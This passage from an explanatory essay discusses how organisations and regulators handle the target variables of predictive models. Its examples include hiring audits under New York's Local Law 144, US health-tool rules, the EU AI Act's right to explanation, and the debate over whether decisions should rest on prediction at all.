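The suit against Eightfold, the other company that ranks candidates, instead alleges that the company built reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent. A win could help applicants see and correct the facts in those reports without establishing whether "likelihood of success" was a sensible thing to predict.

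### Audits of selection rates and health tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires an independent audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that produce scores, the auditor can instead use the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer has to publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. It covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

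A ratio of selection rates gives little information about the target. A lottery would produce a ratio close to 1, whether or not the people selected could do the job. Or suppose that 20% of group A and 30% of group B are well qualified, and a model selects 20% of each. The ratio is 1, but the model rejects at least a third of the qualified people in group B. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but the law does not require anyone to do so.

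Enforcement has also been weak. Mills reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that the state comptroller criticized the law's enforcement in a December 2025 audit.

American health regulators have concentrated on inputs. A 2024 regulation under the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. Hospitals and insurers that receive federal money must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability, among other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The care-programme algorithm used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to examine it for discrimination by those traits. But the algorithm did not use race, so checking its inputs would not have alerted the hospital to the racial gap, which came from predicting cost.

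A separate 2024 federal rule on certified health-record software required developers to describe a predictive tool's output, its intended use, and how they had checked its fairness. This is closer to a duty to disclose the target, although a developer might describe the output as "a risk score" without saying what the score predicts. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements.

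### What an organisation can do itself

An organisation can go further than these laws require, starting by naming a person who has the authority to change the target and the duty to explain it. CarCorp, which sold car-loan leads, changed its target without anyone discussing who would lose a chance of a loan. In Amsterdam, a city official stopped the welfare model and explained why to the council. Two cases are too few to show that naming someone responsible improves decisions, but doing so takes little effort. Courts may assign responsibility anyway, as the judge did in the humanities-grants case.

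The owner should keep a record of the targets the organisation considered and who would have been selected under each. The school district with 2,000 reading places could file its comparison of teachers' referrals with reading tests and the reason for its final choice.

The evidence is stronger for comparing targets than for any other step. Changing the target changed who was selected in both the hospital data and the simulated tax audits. Keeping a record has not been shown to lead organisations to choose better targets. Cost, for example, was still a common target years after researchers published the comparison.

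Lawyers may advise against keeping such a record, because it could help an applicant prove that the employer knew of a less discriminatory alternative and refused it. But a good reason, written down at the time, could also help the employer's defence. That reason should concern the employer's goal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion test because too few Black candidates had passed. The city did not have strong evidence that it would have been liable if it had used the results. An employer that changes its target because the new one identifies better workers is legally safer than one that changes it only to alter the racial mix.

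Buyers need the same information from vendors. A contract can require the vendor to name the exact variable the model predicts, the period it covers, the people missing from the training data and the other targets the vendor tested. It can also give the buyer the right to run its own comparison. Kuehnert and colleagues found that vendors disclose little voluntarily. It is reasonable to expect contracts to work better because the buyer can refuse to pay, but this is not a research finding.

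A review date matters because a target can stop serving the goal after a good start. In the British liver scheme, the early fall in deaths within two years did not last, and officials could see this only because they kept publishing the figures. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish a template by 2 September 2027. A plan that tracks only how well the model predicts its target would not show whether the target still serves the goal. The owner should also decide in advance what would trigger an earlier review, such as a new law, a tighter cut-off, or evidence that people have started gaming the score.

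### Contesting the target

A patient whose records omit a hospital stay can ask for a correction, and a clerk can fix her score without affecting anyone else's. If she objects that the programme should not rank patients by cost, the clerk cannot settle it, because accepting her argument would change the ranking for everyone. An organisation needs to pass such objections to the person responsible for what the model predicts, and publish the answer.

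Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people a limited right to an explanation. Someone significantly affected by a decision that rests on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention what the score predicts, though a generous reading would include it. The right will probably be of little use before December 2027, when the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start.

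AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that the right applies only where EU data protection law does not already give someone a right to an explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), wants explanations that allow people to challenge decisions effectively. If a model's target is flawed, such an explanation would have to cover why the organisation using the model chose that target, not just which inputs lowered someone's score.

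People can contest a target without a lawsuit, as patient groups did with the liver scheme. They objected to what the score counted, without claiming that their members' scores had been miscalculated, and a formal review later recommended changing it. The groups may not have caused that recommendation, but they had organised members, published statistics and a public body to address, none of which a rejected job applicant normally has.

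### Whether to decide by prediction at all

All of these controls assume that prediction is a reasonable way to make such decisions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that it usually is not. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a future outcome and making decisions about individuals based on the predictions. A university that uses applicants' predicted first-year grades to decide admissions fits the definition. A model that copies past admissions decisions does not, and neither does one used to assign police patrols to particular areas, although Wang and colleagues do not consider those systems automatically acceptable.

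In a fictional example, a state gives driving licences to teenagers whom a model rates as unlikely to have an accident. Because accidents are rare, the developers use speeding violations as a proxy. Where a family lives turns out to predict risk, so families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's chances. Teenagers who are refused a licence cannot find out why, and those who get one start to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks.

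Wang and colleagues make seven objections, including that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, that the target may not measure what matters, and that people may game the score. They also argue that social outcomes are hard to predict, and that a proper appeals process uses up much of the money automation was supposed to save. They found at least some evidence for all seven in each of eight real applications. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate until their developers show otherwise, and that developers who cannot answer a set of critical questions should not go ahead.

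Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) come close to the opposite conclusion in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. They argue that an employer who discriminates can hide it among the many things that influence a human judgement, whereas a regulator can inspect an algorithm's data, training procedure and decision rule. One of them, Sendhil Mullainathan, also co-wrote the hospital study, so he knew what a bad target can do.

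In one mathematical model, some firms want to discriminate and the regulator does not know which. Without disclosure, letting firms use more information about applicants helps honest firms predict who will be productive, but it also gives discriminatory firms more ways to screen out a group. If every firm has to disclose its whole algorithm, the regulator can see which information predicts the outcome and can require firms with the same predictions to use the same selection rule. Firms may then use any input that improves prediction, and there is less discrimination than when humans make the decisions.

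They also argue that a biased target is no reason to abandon an algorithm. If an employer knows that performance reviews underrate one group's work, it can rank people within each group by predicted reviews and set a lower cut-off for the underrated group. In the earlier example where a target was 0.3 standard deviations too low for group B, lowering that group's cut-off by the same amount would raise its selection rate from 1.5% to 3%, equal to group A's.

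Rambachan and colleagues' result is compatible with Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel's proof that extra inputs can make a model worse when its target is a proxy, because the two apply to different users. Rambachan and colleagues' decision-maker has beliefs about how the target is wrong and uses them to correct the model's predictions. The proof covers an organisation that uses the predictions without correcting them, as the health system did.

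Lowering the cut-off for a disadvantaged group may not correct for a biased target. Suppose three patients in group B have needs of 10, 10 and 8. Records understate need by 1 point for the first and third, who live near the hospital, and by 4 points for the second, who lives far away. Their scores on the target are therefore 9, 6 and 7. If the hospital lowers group B's cut-off from 8 to 7, the third patient gets a place but the second, who is sicker, still does not. A single adjustment for the whole group cannot correct a ranking that is wrong within the group. In American hiring, it is also illegal, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. Changing the target for everyone avoids both problems.

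The argument by Rambachan and colleagues works in practice only if the model's target is disclosed and someone can compare it with the goal. Neither condition is commonly met. The IRS keeps its selection methods secret, vendors leave forms blank, and the EU's documentation will go mainly to officials. Even full disclosure that a model predicts performance reviews would not show whether managers marked one group down, so a regulator would need other evidence. Rambachan and colleagues also assume in their mathematical model that applicants with the same recorded characteristics are equally productive on average, regardless of group, and an inspector cannot confirm that from the firm's files.

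Wang and colleagues need to show that the alternatives are better, since an organisation that gives up prediction still has to choose among people. Human judgement has a poor record in several of the cases described earlier, including the recruiters Li and colleagues studied and Amsterdam's caseworkers. Wang and colleagues point out that simple formulas that people can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. Such formulas are easier to explain and contest, but one designed to predict cost would still favour patients who spend more.

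The critics must also show that redesign cannot meet their objections. The manufacturer's repeat of the hospital study weakens their objection about measurement, because changing the target removed most of the gap. Their objection about the difference between prediction and benefit is stronger. They say they found no case where an organisation could choose the best action without a causal model, and a better measure of illness would still not have identified the patients whom a care nurse could help.

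The two sides would require much of the same paperwork, since a developer justifying a system and a firm disclosing one must both state what the model predicts. They differ over what should happen while that evidence is missing. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the cost model could not have been used until its maker had justified the target. The hospital would have needed another way to choose patients for its programme in the meantime, and its doctors' review had done little to improve on enrolment by the model's scores alone.
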